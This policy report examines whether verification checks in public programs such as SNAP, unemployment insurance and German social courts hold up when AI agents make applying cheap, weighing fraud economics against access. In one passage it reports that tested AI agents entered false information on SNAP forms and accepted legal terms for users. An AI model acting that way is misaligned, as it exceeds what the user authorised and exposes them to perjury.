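# Which Human-Verification Rules in Public Programs Fail When AI Agents Apply at Scale

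## What verification rules are meant to prove

A verification rule is a step that a public body requires before deciding on an application, so that its staff can tell whether the applicant is real and entitled to what they ask for. Benefit offices ask for a pay stub or a utility bill. Colleges check that a new student exists before releasing aid, election offices ask for proof of address, and some grant agencies cap the number of proposals from one applicant. Officials mostly designed these rules for people who handled their own applications. An AI agent is a system built on a language model that can use tools to take steps such as filling in forms, sending messages or making calls. Such agents can now do much of the work of applying.

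Whether a rule survives that depends on what it was supposed to prove. People talk about "verification" as if it were one thing, but a rule may be trying to establish any of five:

1. **Existence**: a real person with these details exists.
2. **Identity**: the applicant is that person.
3. **Uniqueness**: the person has applied only once, or no more often than the limit allows.
4. **Condition**: the person meets some requirement, such as living in the county or earning below a threshold.
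5. **Effort**: the person cares enough about the outcome to go to some trouble.

An application can easily meet one of these requirements without meeting the others. A stolen identity (a real person's details used without consent) meets the existence requirement but not the identity requirement. A synthetic identity, an invented person assembled from real and false details, should fail the existence requirement, though the real details can hide that. A proposed personhood credential, a digital token showing that its holder is one real person without revealing which one, would prove existence and uniqueness but not identity.

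Identity proofing, the process of establishing that an applicant is a particular real person, deals with the first two and part of the third. *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Abruzzi and colleagues, 2025), the US government's technical standard, divides it into three steps. Resolution picks out a single individual among the people a service deals with. Validation confirms that the evidence is genuine and accurate. Verification confirms that the evidence belongs to the person presenting it. This step would include a liveness check, which is meant to show that a face on camera belongs to a person who is present, not to a recording or generated video. The standard has three levels of assurance. The lowest is meant to limit automated mass enrolment, while the highest requires a trained staff member to deal with the applicant on site and collect a biometric such as a fingerprint. The standard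 explicitly excludes entitlement, so someone can pass identity proofing even if their income is over a program's limit.

Agencies seldom list effort as a requirement, unlike the other things verification rules are meant to prove. *Responding to AI-driven demand on public systems*, by the British civic-technology group mySociety, argues that effort still limits participation in many public processes. Fewer people object to a planning application or file an information request than would if it were easy. Officials may then treat the number of objections as a measure of how strongly people feel, which becomes less accurate as objections get easier to write.

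### One application, from form to payment

SNAP, the US food assistance program, is a good example because the federal regulations in the eCFR, the government's online code, describe each step. An applicant can file with only a name, an address and a signature, and on a website, clicking "Submit" can count as the signature. At this point the office relies only on self-attestation, which means accepting the applicant's own statement of a fact without checking it. The applicant does sign under penalty of perjury, but that should deter someone using a false name less than someone using their real one.

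The state sends the applicant's Social Security number to the Social Security Administration to check that it belongs to somebody, which is evidence of existence. The office must also verify who is applying, but the rules are deliberately lenient. Applicants can use a driver's license, a work or school ID, a birth certificate or a wage stub, and the office may not insist on any particular one. A wage stub is decent evidence that a person of that name has a job, but because it normally has no photograph, it is very weak evidence that the person who sent it in is the person named on it. So a check that the regulations list under "identity" can in practice be a check of existence.

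Residence and income are conditions. The office usually confirms residence from papers such as rent receipts and utility bills. For income, it looks at pay stubs and also uses data matching, comparing an application with records the government or a third party already holds. Matching is routine across US agencies, and the Congressional Research Service's *Computer Matching and Privacy Protection* notes that some programs compare millions of records. Once documents are easy to fake, it matters a lot that the pay stub comes from the applicant while the wage record comes from another agency. If the papers are missing or doubtful, the office can instead ask a landlord, employer or neighbor to confirm the facts, in person or by phone. This is a fallback route, an alternative for applicants who have failed the main check or can't complete it.

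The household must also complete an interview. It is face to face by default, but a state may interview everyone by telephone, and the household may send an authorized representative. The interviewer has to resolve unclear and incomplete answers, so the conversation is mainly about eligibility conditions. Meeting the applicant in person adds some evidence of identity. The interview also takes a fixed amount of someone's time, which makes it the closest thing in the process to a test of effort, though that isn't its stated purpose.

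A separate system, the National Accuracy Clearinghouse, checks uniqueness by looking for people drawing SNAP in more than one state. FNS, the federal agency in charge of SNAP, requires states to match on name, Social Security number and date of birth because a pilot that matched on the number alone produced more false positives (FNS 2023). States can include only people whose Social Security numbers they have. They are still working toward nationwide coverage, according to the agency's page on the *SNAP National Accuracy Clearinghouse (NAC)*.

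An eligible household should have its benefits within 30 days. For households with almost no money (one of the tests is under $150 a month in income and no more than $100 in cash and savings), the deadline is seven days. The office must still verify identity in these urgent cases, but it can't hold up the payment solely because it hasn't yet confirmed residence or income. The Social Security number can also come later, though the clearinghouse can't include that person until it does. These checks can be postponed because a family with no food can't wait for a landlord to call back. Only the first month or two of benefits is at risk, since the household has to complete the postponed checks before benefits continue.

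### What an agent can do, and for whom

Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026), in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, define AI agents broadly enough to include consumer chatbots that can search the web. They then ask which parts of administrative burden (the learning, paperwork and stress that a procedure imposes on the people who use it) an agent could relieve. An agent can read the rules and explain them in plain language, compare them with a person's circumstances, and write the supporting text. It can fill in the form, work through the website, and find and attach documents. It can also keep track of deadlines and make follow-up calls in a synthetic voice. For a SNAP application, that covers most of the work before the interview. An agent can't attend an appointment in person. Although agents can do all these other tasks, in the surges that Schmitz and colleagues collected,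 people mostly had a model write the text and did the rest by hand.

Nothing on that list depends on whether the application is honest. If a parent with two jobs has an agent fill in the form and she is entitled to the money, the program is working as intended. But enough applicants like her can overwhelm an office. Agentic flooding occurs when AI agents increase the number or complexity of requests to a government service enough to strain it, and it can happen even if every claim is true.

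A fraud ring's agent takes the same steps with different inputs. *Testimony of Dr. David Maimon* (2026), given to a House subcommittee, describes a division of labor. Some people supply identities, others prepare applications, and others open accounts, move the funds and turn them into usable assets. One product is the ghost student, a false enrolment made to collect student aid, usually under a stolen identity. Maimon spoke for SentiLink, a company that sells identity checks, so he has a commercial reason to stress the threat, but his team does watch the markets where these services are sold. In the structure he describes, an agent replaces the people who prepare applications, but somebody still has to get the money out.

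In a third case, a real person lies about a condition. Schmitz and colleagues mention attempts in Brazil to get disability benefits with AI-generated medical certificates. Identity proofing can't catch these claimants, because they are who they say they are. In what follows, "false applicant" means anyone seeking a payment they aren't entitled to, in their own name or somebody else's.

### When a rule fails

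Suppose a false applicant has a chance *p* of getting through, the payment is *B*, and each attempt costs *c*. The average gain per attempt is

*pB* − *c*

and attacking the program pays whenever *p* is greater than *c*/*B*.

The reasoning comes from *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (Herley, 2012), which treats the scammer as an investor who makes a net gain on each good target and a loss on each bad one. If a success brings in *B*, an attempt costs *c*, and a share *p* of targets are good, the expected return per attempt is *p*(*B* − *c*) − (1 − *p*)*c*, or *pB* − *c*. In Herley's example, if 1 percent of targets are good, the net gain from a success must be 99 times the cost of an attempt before it is worth attacking everybody. If attempts cost almost nothing, as with spam, attacking everybody is worthwhile at almost any success rate.

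Now take a rule that stops 99 percent of false attempts on a $1,000 payment. All the figures in this table are illustrative.

| Situation | *p* | *B* | *c* | Average gain per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person prepares each application | 1% | $1,000 | $50 | −$40 |
| An agent prepares each application | 1% | $1,000 | $4 | +$6 |
| Agent, and the rule now stops 99.9% | 0.1% | $1,000 | $4 | −$3 |
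| Agent, and only $300 goes out before further checks | 1% | $300 | $4 | −$1 |
| Agent, and each application needs a $20 office visit | 1% | $1,000 | $24 | −$14 |

In the second row, a ring that makes 10,000 attempts spends $40,000, collects 100 payments worth $100,000 in total and keeps $60,000. The rule still catches 99 in 100 false applications, as it did in the first row, but fraud that was not worth attempting is now profitable. The agency also has to turn away 9,900 false applications.

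In the last row, the office visit costs every applicant $20. An honest applicant pays that once, but a false applicant who succeeds one time in a hundred pays $2,000 per success. A flat cost affects the two groups this differently only if *p* is already small. If the ring's documents pass half the time, the visit adds just $40 to the cost of each success. The $20 is also an average, and some entitled people don't apply because of the visit.

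A rule therefore works if it lowers *p* or raises *c* for false applicants by much more than it burdens real ones. It fails if false applicants can still profit after getting past it, or if it deters them only by putting a similar burden on the people the program is for.

Each of the three quantities is harder to estimate than it looks in the table. An attacker will choose the easiest route, including any fallback, so *p* is the pass rate on that route. Temoshok and colleagues recognize this and require the different routes to provide comparable assurance. *B* should be only what the attacker keeps. As Herley points out, few computer programs output cash, and emptying a bank account means recruiting and managing people to move the money. If that cost half of each $1,000, the gain in the second row would fall from $6 to $1.

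Maimon reports that complete stolen identity packages can cost only a few dollars. This is good evidence about one part of *c*, but a whole attempt may also involve a document, an account and some risk of arrest. The part of *c* that recurs with every attempt matters most. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, from Microsoft Research, separates attacks whose cost hardly rises with the number of targets from attacks that need effort for each one. Agents move writing and form-filling from the second group to the first, but they don't do this for a trip to an office.

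An investigator who gets one false application through has shown that *p* is above zero, but not that a large-scale attack would be worthwhile. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) argues that large-scale attacks have to be profitable on average. Knowing the name of someone's dog may occasionally get an attacker into a bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the information is worth.

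### Why a limit per person needs identity proofing

A limit of one application per person can stop someone from using an agent to file thousands of forms. But an office can't count people directly. It counts names and ID numbers, so the limit gets weaker the more easily one person can apply under several of them.

American unemployment insurance lacked that link in 2020, well before AI agents could have played a part. Under the pandemic relief law, a claimant could file in only one state. The Department of Labor Office of Inspector General (2021), in *The Employment and Training Administration (ETA) Needs to Ensure State Workforce Agencies*, found that somebody had used one Social Security number to file in 40 states, and that 29 of them paid a total of $222,532. Between March and October 2020, claimants used 226,829 numbers in two or more states each and received over $3.5 billion. The Inspector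 General called these payments only potentially fraudulent, but a later audit for the Department of Labor Office of Inspector General (2025) found that seven of the ten state agencies it tested had confirmed fraud among such claims.

Each state could have been right that the claimant appeared only once in its own files. Resolution, as the identity standard uses the term, means picking out one person among those a service deals with. Here the limit applied nationwide, but each state's files covered only that state. A shared system for comparing claims was available, but its use was optional. By December 2020, 32 of the 54 agencies used it at least partly, and duplicate claims turned up both in states that used it and in states that didn't.

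Better matching would catch a number that turns up 40 times, but not 40 stolen identities that each turn up once, because none of those records is a duplicate. To catch those, the office has to establish that the applicant is the person named. The two controls affect *c* differently. Matching forces the attacker to buy a new identity for every attempt instead of spreading the price of one over 40, and identity proofing makes each of those identities harder to use. If an identity costs a few dollars and nobody checks who is using it, a one-per-person rule lets an attacker apply once for every few dollars spent.

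Schmitz and colleagues recommend strong digital identity because it lets an agency automatically enforce limits per claimant. They add that such limits are unlikely to help when the problem is the length and complexity of each request. By the comparative test, a limit of one application per claimant is very attractive in itself because it doesn't burden honest applicants who only wanted to apply once. However, the identity proofing behind it burdens every applicant.

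## Four views of what AI agents change

Identity proofing burdens every applicant, so an agency should have a good idea of what AI agents have changed before it adds more. Extra checks seem worth the burden if fraud rings file most of the new applications, but they mostly burden eligible people if most of the new applicants are people who finally have help with the forms. People who work on this hold roughly four views, and quite a few hold two at once.

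On July 15, 2026, the House Subcommittee on Government Operations heard four witnesses on fraud and identity. Two work for companies that sell identity verification, and a third works for the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The Democratic minority invited the fourth, from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). According to Biometric Update's *AI fraud fuels debate over continuous identity verification*, the central conflict was how far agencies should go in continuously re-checking people and matching their records across programs. Chairman Pete Sessions, a Texas Republican, urged agencies to consider continuous checks.

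### Program integrity

Agencies often confirm that a name, date of birth and Social Security number belong together, then treat the match as proof of identity, so a stolen identity will pass. Burris (2026), who heads the public sector business of the identity company Socure, called this model "close to obsolete" at the hearing. He would also scrap security questions about a previous address or a mother's maiden name, since years of data breaches have made the answers easy to find or buy.

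Burris's most striking evidence is a ring that used generative AI to create 24,148 synthetic identities and submitted 35,894 false applications in about 30 days, or roughly 1,200 a day. These figures are Socure's own, count attempts rather than payments, and mix commercial and government targets. Burris also describes two much smaller rings that targeted public programs. One made more than 60 attempts in five weeks, and the other made 36 in four months. Both used stolen identities with made-up contact details. This seems to be the usual method, since by his count fraudsters who target government favor stolen identities over invented ones by almost four to one. It's unclear how much of this fraud involved AI agents. The large ring created its identities with generative AI, but it could have submitted the applications with ordinary scripts.

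Maimon, a criminology professor at Georgia State University and SentiLink's head of fraud insights, proposes a more specific remedy. He thinks self-attestation was the biggest weakness that criminals exploited in pandemic unemployment insurance and business loans, because agencies lacked the time or authority to check claims before paying. He would compare reported income with tax records, payroll systems or state wage databases instead of asking for a pay stub. To verify identity, he wants agencies to check how long a phone number, email address or device has been linked to a name, and whether those details have appeared together before. AI tools can produce a convincing face, but they can't yet produce that kind of history to go with it. The House Oversight Committee's *Hearing Wrap Up* (2026) quotes him comparing these checks to the days when the man at the bank knew your family and where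 you worked.

Maimon would also pay large sums in stages, with enough up front for immediate needs and the rest after verification. That lowers *B* without delaying the money a family needs right away. He wants agencies to rely less on documents and selfies, and differs somewhat from Burris, who would keep them as two signals among many and repeat the checks over the life of an account.

Both men's employers sell the kind of service they recommend. SentiLink says it helps verify more than 3 million people a day. Socure has over 150 public sector customers and helped build the student aid screening that Burris cites as proof that his approach works. His other example, a Treasury pilot that used the full federal death records, is less open to that objection. The pilot prevented or recovered $113.5 million in improper payments, about 23 times what it cost. Dead payees are probably the easiest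 to catch, though, so checks on living applicants may return much less.

Cruz Cain (2026), who has no commercial interest in the matter, also supports this diagnosis. In *Identity Verification*, her testimony for GAO, she said that GAO has urged agencies to assume that criminals already have people's identity information and to build their up-front checks accordingly. She also reported that fraudulent accounts had passed identity proofing at Login.gov, the federal government's shared sign-in service.

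### Access

The access view grew out of research on administrative burden. Schmitz and colleagues based their list of what agents can do on a 2015 paper by Donald Moynihan, Pamela Herd and Hope Harvey, who divided the burden into learning, compliance and psychological costs. In *Using administrative burden to assess new feature ideas*, AI Studio, a UK government team, asks whether agents could take on all three.

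People who hold this view think friction screens out the wrong people. Schmitz and colleagues argue that it disproportionately deters people who are poorer, less comfortable with technology or otherwise vulnerable, and that some governments knowingly tolerate it because it keeps claims down. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions bases its benefit budgets on past take-up, so a budget could run short if everyone entitled to the benefit claimed it, even if there were no false claims.

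We would expect applications to surge when applying gets easier. When Boston introduced an app for requesting city services, reports rose by 33 percent. Schmitz and colleagues collected 84 recent surges that officials or credible outsiders had linked to AI, and most involved ordinary people acting in good faith. This is decent evidence that honest surges happen, but it doesn't show what share of all applications are honest, because officials notice AI use most easily in long written submissions. A false claim on a short structured form may look like any other claim.

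Propel, a private company that serves benefit recipients, is drafting a standard for AI agents that help them, so it has a commercial interest in agencies allowing those agents. In *How should AI agents help people manage benefits?*, Propel points out that 17 million people lost Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people on low incomes, for procedural reasons after the pandemic. Some of them were presumably no longer eligible, but a missing form doesn't show that someone is ineligible.

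Propel acknowledges that help can go badly wrong. When it tested leading agents on SNAP applications, they found the right website, started the application and, at their best, uploaded documents. They also entered false information and accepted legal terms on the user's behalf, which is alarming on a form that people sign under penalty of perjury. Help also went wrong without AI agents in 2015, when Intuit, the maker of TurboTax, began faxing SNAP applications for its customers and listed itself as their authorized representative. Nobody was trying to steal anything, but states received applications containing nothing but symbols, and Intuit soon shut the service down.

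mySociety worries that swamped offices will bring friction back without deciding whom they mean to deter. It would rather they chose their criteria openly. The British Academy, for instance, makes some choices at random among applications that score above a cutoff. mySociety has its own stake here, since it runs a website that helps people file information requests. But the worry is reasonable. Governments had already responded with friction in 14 of the 84 surges, and Schmitz and colleagues note that fees and in-person appointments are much quicker to introduce than a redesigned service. They add that friction may not stop people acting in bad faith. An extra online form might cost a tired parent an evening, but it costs a fraud ring's agent almost nothing.

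### Digital credentials

Jeremy Grant, coordinator of an industry group called the Better Identity Coalition, would prefer that agencies stop judging pictures to verify identity. In IT Brew's *Is a mobile driver’s license the answer to deepfake attacks?* (2026), he says generative AI can now convincingly fake any photo, video or voice. The usual remote check compares a photo of a driver's license with a selfie. If a thief has put his own face on somebody else's license, the two will match because both show the thief.

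Grant's alternative is the mobile driver's license, which a state issues to a person's phone. The state signs the data digitally, so any alteration makes the signature fail. The phone also holds a secret cryptographic key and can prove it has the key without revealing it. Grant favors these licenses because AI can imitate a face but can't fake possession of that key. Okta, which is building a product to check these licenses, makes the same argument in terms of certainty, saying that a selfie check produces a probability, while a signature either verifies or doesn't.

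Okta concedes that a thief might still steal a phone's PIN or force its owner to unlock it, but replies that such attacks happen one at a time, while a fraud ring can send thousands of fake selfies. This is a good argument about the effort fraud takes, as long as the state issued the license to the right person. It applies only to identity, not to eligibility conditions such as income.

Companies with a financial interest also support this view. According to Biometric Update's *Better Identity Coalition launches to advocate for next generation identity tools*, the coalition's founding members included the identity vendors IDEMIA and Onfido, along with JPMorgan Chase, Visa and other financial companies. The banks' interest differs somewhat from the vendors', since a bank that loses money to impostors gains only if the credentials work. Grant wants federal funding to help states issue them,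 and Cruz Cain notes that members of Congress introduced a bill with a grant program for this purpose in January 2026. Only about 20 states had begun issuing mobile licenses when Grant spoke.

The ACLU's witness was the main opponent of this plan at the hearing. Stanley (2026), in *Emerging Fraud Threats and the Evolving Fraud Landscape*, argued that once showing ID takes one tap, shops and websites will demand it everywhere. He also objected that the technical standard behind mobile licenses has included ways to track where people present them. But he would accept a cryptographic credential that could confirm someone lives in a county without giving the address, provided that it left no trail and that people could still use physical documents. Grant also calls a national ID card a privacy disaster, but he sees the mobile license as a way to avoid one, while Stanley thinks it would lead to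 one.

### Old weaknesses

Bagdoyan (2025), who directs forensic audits at GAO, told Congress that the federal health insurance marketplace had approved nearly all of GAO's fictitious applicants for 2024 and 2025. GAO had seen similar results for 2014 to 2016, years before chatbots could produce fake pay stubs. On this view, talk of AI gives program managers an excuse. GAO found that the agency running the marketplace had assessed its fraud risks in 2018 but had not used the assessment to develop an antifraud strategy.

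Better identity checks may be the wrong fix if the problem is a program's design. The government can pay the marketplace subsidy directly to an insurer, and when the subsidy covers the whole premium, a person can be enrolled for months without receiving a bill. Roll Call's *ACA marketplace allowed fake enrollees, possible fraud, GAO says* (2025) reports that critics want every enrollee to pay some minimum premium. Somebody would then have to keep paying for each fake enrollee, but every poor family in the program would have to pay too.

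GAO has no product to sell, but Republican lawmakers had requested its investigation, according to Axios' *Obamacare exchanges vulnerable to fraud* (2025). The report came out during a political fight over the larger subsidies, shortly before Senate votes on renewing them.

The history is hard to dispute, but it doesn't show that AI changes little. If a check already lets nearly everyone through, AI can't raise *p* much, but it can still lower *c*. Weak checks may have been tolerable only while few people bothered to exploit them.

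### Common ground

Hardly anyone claims that AI created the problem. Maimon says the pandemic revealed weaknesses that were already there. Talcove, in testimony to a Senate committee, says much the same of emergency programs and singles out self-attestation as particularly vulnerable. Nobody at the July hearing defended name-and-number matching as proof of identity. Stanley also called current remote checks deeply problematic, partly because they require a camera, a good connection and some technical skill. FedScoop's *Federal response needed to fight AI-fueled digital identity fraud, panel says* reports that all the witnesses agreed that the Privacy Act of 1974, which governs how federal agencies handle personal records, is out of date.

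Burris goes further and denies any trade-off between access and security. He says they are the same objective, since a good system accepts the right people and rejects the wrong ones. A more accurate check can improve both. But once an agency has chosen a check, it still has to decide how strict to make it, and a stricter setting will usually turn away more real people along with the fake applicants.

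### Where the views part

1. Who is applying? The witnesses used different GAO figures. Burris cited annual federal fraud losses of $233 billion to $521 billion, an estimate that covers all kinds of fraud and draws on data from 2018 to 2022, including the pandemic. Stanley cited $186 billion in improper payments in 2025, of which 82 percent were overpayments to people or organizations entitled to some amount. Neither figure counts false applicants. Stanley is right that identity proofing can't fix overpayments, but Maimon's income checks might fix the ones where a household reported the wrong wage.

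2. Which checks still tell real applicants from false ones? Maimon trusts a person's history, Grant trusts a cryptographic key, and Burris trusts a changing mixture of signals. Burris also reports that rings have learned to avoid the reused emails, reused devices and suspicious locations that once gave them away. A patient ring could presumably let an invented identity build up a history too, though waiting would add to its costs.

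3. Whom do stricter checks exclude? Burris says more than 92 percent of legitimate student aid applicants pass the new screening automatically. If a program with 10 million honest applicants had a pass rate of 92 percent, 800,000 of them would need some other way through. Stanley notes that about one in ten Americans has no smartphone, and over a fifth of those above 65. Burris himself says that young people, recent immigrants and people who have had unstable housing are often missing from credit files. They may also lack the long record at one address or phone number that Maimon wants agencies to look for.

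4. Would digital credentials do better? They should make impersonation harder for anyone who applies with one. But Stanley insists, with good reason, that people without phones must be able to use paper documents or appear in person, and that fallback route would be open to false applicants too.

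## Are the new applications false, or real people using AI?

The broadest evidence on who is behind the new applications is a set of 84 surges that Schmitz and colleagues collected, but their method limits what it can show. They searched 12 countries and 13 areas of government, such as benefits, courts, tax and information requests. For each pairing of country and area, they asked a language model with web search to list services that might be seeing a surge driven by AI, which produced 2,288 candidates. They then had models research and criticize each case, and Schmitz made the final decisions.

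A case had to meet three criteria:

1. There is a plausible, specific way for AI to make the service cheaper to use. A chatbot might write a complaint, for example, that people can then submit online.
2. Demand has changed in a way that fits this mechanism. A rising count was not enough without an official statement or another good source.
3. The government body itself, or a reputable outside source, has attributed the change to AI.

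Only 84 candidates, about 4 percent, met all three criteria. They came from 11 jurisdictions, and in 58 of them officials themselves made the link to AI. The 4 percent figure doesn't estimate how many government services are flooded, because the candidates were services the model had already picked out as possibly flooded. The third criterion excluded the most candidates, and a flooded service could fail it simply because nobody had publicly blamed AI.

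Schmitz and colleagues found that the number of requests rose in 50 cases (60 percent), which they call quantitative flooding, and that requests became more complex in 76 (90 percent), which they call qualitative flooding. Both happened in 42 cases, so only eight involved more requests without more complex ones. In 87 percent of cases, people used a model to produce legal-sounding text easily, and agents working through websites on their own were not yet evident. Most cases involved people acting in good faith, but a few were organized campaigns that sent in masses of information requests or voter-roll challenges.

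### The German social courts

Germany's social courts hear disputes about benefits, pensions and public health insurance. Claimants pay no court fees, but many struggle to find a lawyer because lawyers earn low flat fees in this field. Someone who can't wait for a full judgment can ask for an urgent provisional order. At the social court in Duisburg, urgent cases took under two months on average in 2025, while lawsuits took nearly 14 months.

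Urgent cases at the Sozialgericht Duisburg, a German social court, rose by 53.2 percent in 2025, from 705 to 1,080, according to its annual report, *Pressebericht 2025* (2026). Lawsuits rose by only 10.2 percent. The increase in urgent cases began in the second half of the year, and many of the applicants had no lawyer. Judges regularly found submissions that relied on invented law or nonexistent rulings, a well-known chatbot error. The court thinks AI was probably a major cause of the increase.

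Schmitz and colleagues cite a 55 percent rise in caseload at some German social courts and mention letters of more than 4,000 pages. The 55 percent may cover only urgent cases, since it is close to Duisburg's figure for those and far from its 13.4 percent rise in all cases.

The surge looks less dramatic over a longer period. The table combines Duisburg's figures with figures for the state of Hesse (Hessisches Landessozialgericht, *Die hessische Sozialgerichtsbarkeit 2025/2026*, 2026) and figures from North Rhine-Westphalia's justice ministry (JM NRW, *Geschäftsentwicklung der Klagen vor den Sozialgerichten*, 2026).

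| Court or state | New cases | 2016 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duisburg | All | 13,343 | 9,570 | 10,850 |
| Duisburg | Urgent, basic income support | 1,273 | 503 | 728 |
| Hesse | All | 23,289 | 17,067 | 20,330 |
| Hesse | Basic income support | 6,793 | 3,461 | 4,927 |
| North Rhine-Westphalia | Lawsuits | 80,052 | 60,671 | 66,308 |

Every figure for 2025 is below the one for 2016, before ChatGPT existed, so rising volume alone is weak evidence of AI use. Wilhelm Wolf, president of Hesse's higher social court, links the extra cases to a weak economy, rising living costs and welfare reforms. He blames AI for the length of the submissions. But cases continued to rise in 2026. Hesse's courts received 6,138 in the first quarter, 46 percent more than a year earlier, and at that pace the year's total would exceed that of 2016.

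The growth in 2026 has been concentrated in urgent cases. *Zwischen Ebbe und Flut* (Sell, 2026) reports that lawsuits against jobcentres rose by about 19 percent nationwide from January to July and urgent cases by 125 percent, citing figures published by two advocacy groups and a lawyers' association. One of the groups says jobcentres have become shockingly harsh. In an interview in *Künstliche Intelligenz vor Gericht* (Rath, 2026), the president of the Federal Social Court attributes the rise to AI and warns that it could block the courts.

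Both explanations could be right. Losing benefits gives people a reason to go to court, and a chatbot lets them do it without a lawyer. Separating the two would take better data.

Whatever the cause, these claimants are almost certainly real people. They are normally contesting a decision an agency has already made about them, so a stolen identity would be little use. Many also have valid complaints. According to Sell, about a third of the jobcentre lawsuits that ended in 2025 led to at least a partial correction.

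A surge of hopeless claims should pull the success rate down. In Saxony, the success rate in lawsuits that ended in a ruling fell from 23.4 percent in 2024 to 21.2 percent in 2025, according to Medienservice Sachsen, the state government's press service. Lawsuits take so long that many of these probably began before the surge. Urgent cases are a better test, and their success rate fell from 26.1 to 24.4 percent.

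Suppose Saxony's urgent cases rose by half, as Duisburg's did. For every 100 earlier cases, 26 of them successful, there would now be 150, about 37 of them successful. If the earlier applicants' chances hadn't changed, about 21 percent of the 50 extra cases would have succeeded. Saxony's actual growth may have been different, but it seems unlikely that nearly all the newcomers were wasting the court's time. Deutschlandfunk's *Immer mehr KI-Klagen an Sozialgerichten* (2026) reports that Saxony and Hesse have nevertheless proposed a court fee.

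Some honest people submit applications containing false statements they never noticed. Hesse's higher social court says that the facts in AI-written submissions fairly often don't match reality, and that claimants trust the chatbot's legal assessment more than the court's. Propel also saw leading AI agents enter false information on SNAP applications. A check for false statements would catch these honest applicants along with the liars. Identity proofing wouldn't help with their mistakes, or with very long submissions such as a 4,000-page letter.

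American courts may be seeing something similar. According to a study described in Futurism, the share of lawsuits that people other than prisoners filed without a lawyer rose from a long-run average of 11 percent to nearly 17 percent by the end of 2025. The researchers think chatbots are the likely reason.

### Why short forms would escape notice

A short form such as a SNAP application has little room for the signs of chatbot writing that show up in court submissions. Officials could notice only that more applications were arriving, which also happens when a factory closes or a rule changes. They would have no particular reason to mention AI, so the case would fail the third criterion. Schmitz and colleagues raise this possibility, and it may explain why they found so few cases where only the number of requests rose.

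This gap is serious because some of the payments that most attract fraud rings require only a short form, and rings have good reason to make their applications look ordinary. The search was also skewed toward honest users, since its instructions to the model described flooding as a surge driven by "AI use by citizens", which doesn't really suggest a ring working through a list of stolen identities. The small number of organized campaigns in the dataset is therefore weak evidence that organized fraud is rare.

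The dataset also doesn't prove that AI caused the surges in honest applications. Only 25 of the 84 cases have volume figures over time, and some of those rises began before ChatGPT's release. Schmitz and colleagues make no causal claims and don't estimate how common flooding is. They argue that so many sources in different countries are unlikely to have made the same mistake independently. That argument is reasonable for the collection as a whole, but officials read the same news, so their mistakes may not be independent, and an office that needs more staff has a reason to blame AI.

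To help officials judge which services are exposed, Schmitz and colleagues propose a risk matrix with 13 factors. Five of them affect how likely a flood is:

- how capable agents are
- how many people have access to them
- how easily agents can use the service's website or forms
- how much effort an application takes
- how much the applicant stands to gain

The other eight affect how bad a flood would be. They include how much extra demand the office can absorb, whether the law requires it to process every request, and whether its budget is based on many entitled people not applying.

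The German social courts score badly on several of these factors. They accept very long submissions, the cases are often worth money to the claimant, and, as the judges' association NRV (2026) points out, judges must check AI-written arguments carefully. Schmitz and colleagues expect the greatest near-term risk in services like these, where the payoff is high and the paperwork used to put people off. Tax returns are another example. But Schmitz and colleagues drew the factors from theory and earlier surges as well as their own cases, and they haven't tested whether the matrix predicts anything.

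The matrix also measures strain, which is a different problem from fraud. If a computer can approve a structured form without a caseworker, the service should cope well with a surge in applications. But if the identity check is weak, the service will also pay false applicants quickly.

### What counts of organized fraud leave out

Much of the recent evidence on organized false applications comes from companies that sell ways to stop them. The large ring that Burris described at the July hearing is good evidence that automated campaigns happen, but it isn't clear how much of its volume reached any public program. The two smaller rings he described did target public programs, but they made about 12 and two attempts a week, and one person could manage either workload by hand.

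Turning such a count into a fraud rate requires knowing how many honest people applied to the same places. If the large ring had sent all 35,894 of its applications to one program that received 100,000 honest ones that month, it would have accounted for 26 percent of all applications. If it had spread them across a vendor's whole client base, with 10 million honest applications, its share would have been less than 0.4 percent. In either case, the ring would have received nothing if the screening had stopped every attempt.

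Which agencies buy screening could also bias the vendor's data in either direction. An agency may buy it because a fraud ring has already attacked, in which case the vendor's clients would see more fraud than the average program. But rings may also move to programs without screening, where the vendor would never see their applications.

The number of attempts also differs from the number of false applicants. The large ring made about one and a half applications per invented identity. If a ring keeps trying after each rejection, better screening can increase the number of attempts.

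The number of flagged applications is also a poor measure of how many are false. Suppose a program has 95,000 honest applicants and 5,000 false ones. If 92 percent of the honest applicants pass automatically, roughly the rate Burris gives for student aid, the screening holds up the other 7,600. Even if it also stops every false applicant, about 60 percent of the applicants it holds up are honest.

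Some of the growth in fraud may not come from fraud rings. Singal (2026), in *AI may be creating new fraudsters, not just enabling existing ones*, reports on Socure research suggesting that AI is expanding consumer fraud, with offenders using genuine identities against more businesses. A check that only establishes whether a person exists would miss this kind of fraud. But the finding is about businesses, so it doesn't show how many applicants for public benefits are lying.

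Inspectors general and auditors are better placed to measure this, since they can examine an agency's own files and have no product to sell. Graham (2026), in *AI ‘is changing the game’ in fraud threats and prevention efforts*, quotes Chad Bungard of the Social Security inspector general's office as saying that "the criminals are looking towards AI to commit fraud." This warning doesn't include a rate. GAO's undercover applications to the health insurance marketplace are much stronger evidence, but they measure how often false applications get through, not how many people send them.

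It's also uncertain how often agents complete a whole application. The best agents in Propel's test got as far as uploading documents, but they didn't take a real claim through to payment. Burris's rings aren't clear evidence either, since they may have used ordinary scripts. Agents are improving quickly, and Schmitz and colleagues' volume figures stop in 2025, so their finding about website navigation may already be out of date.

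### How the mix varies by program

The evidence is strongest for courts and appeals, where the extra users seem to be overwhelmingly real people. The agency usually has a file on them already, and there is little sign in the German success rates that their claims are much worse than other people's. More identity proofing there would add a burden with almost no benefit. Complaints and information requests are probably similar, apart from the occasional organized campaign. Public comments are a separate problem because commenters receive no payment and the dispute is over how many people the submissions represent.

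It's much harder to tell whether new applications are false when a benefit depends on a medical condition or on income, because a real person can send a false certificate or pay stub. The AI-generated medical certificates in Brazil show that people try this, but not how many do. A rise in applications could include both more eligible people and more people who lie.

The mix of false and real applications is most uncertain in programs that pay new applicants quickly based on a short form, such as unemployment insurance and some student aid. Organized fraud is a problem in these programs, and was one before AI agents could have helped. But by making forms easier to complete, AI would also bring in honest people who had previously given up. If applications rise by 20 percent, an office can't tell from the total whether to hire more caseworkers or more investigators.

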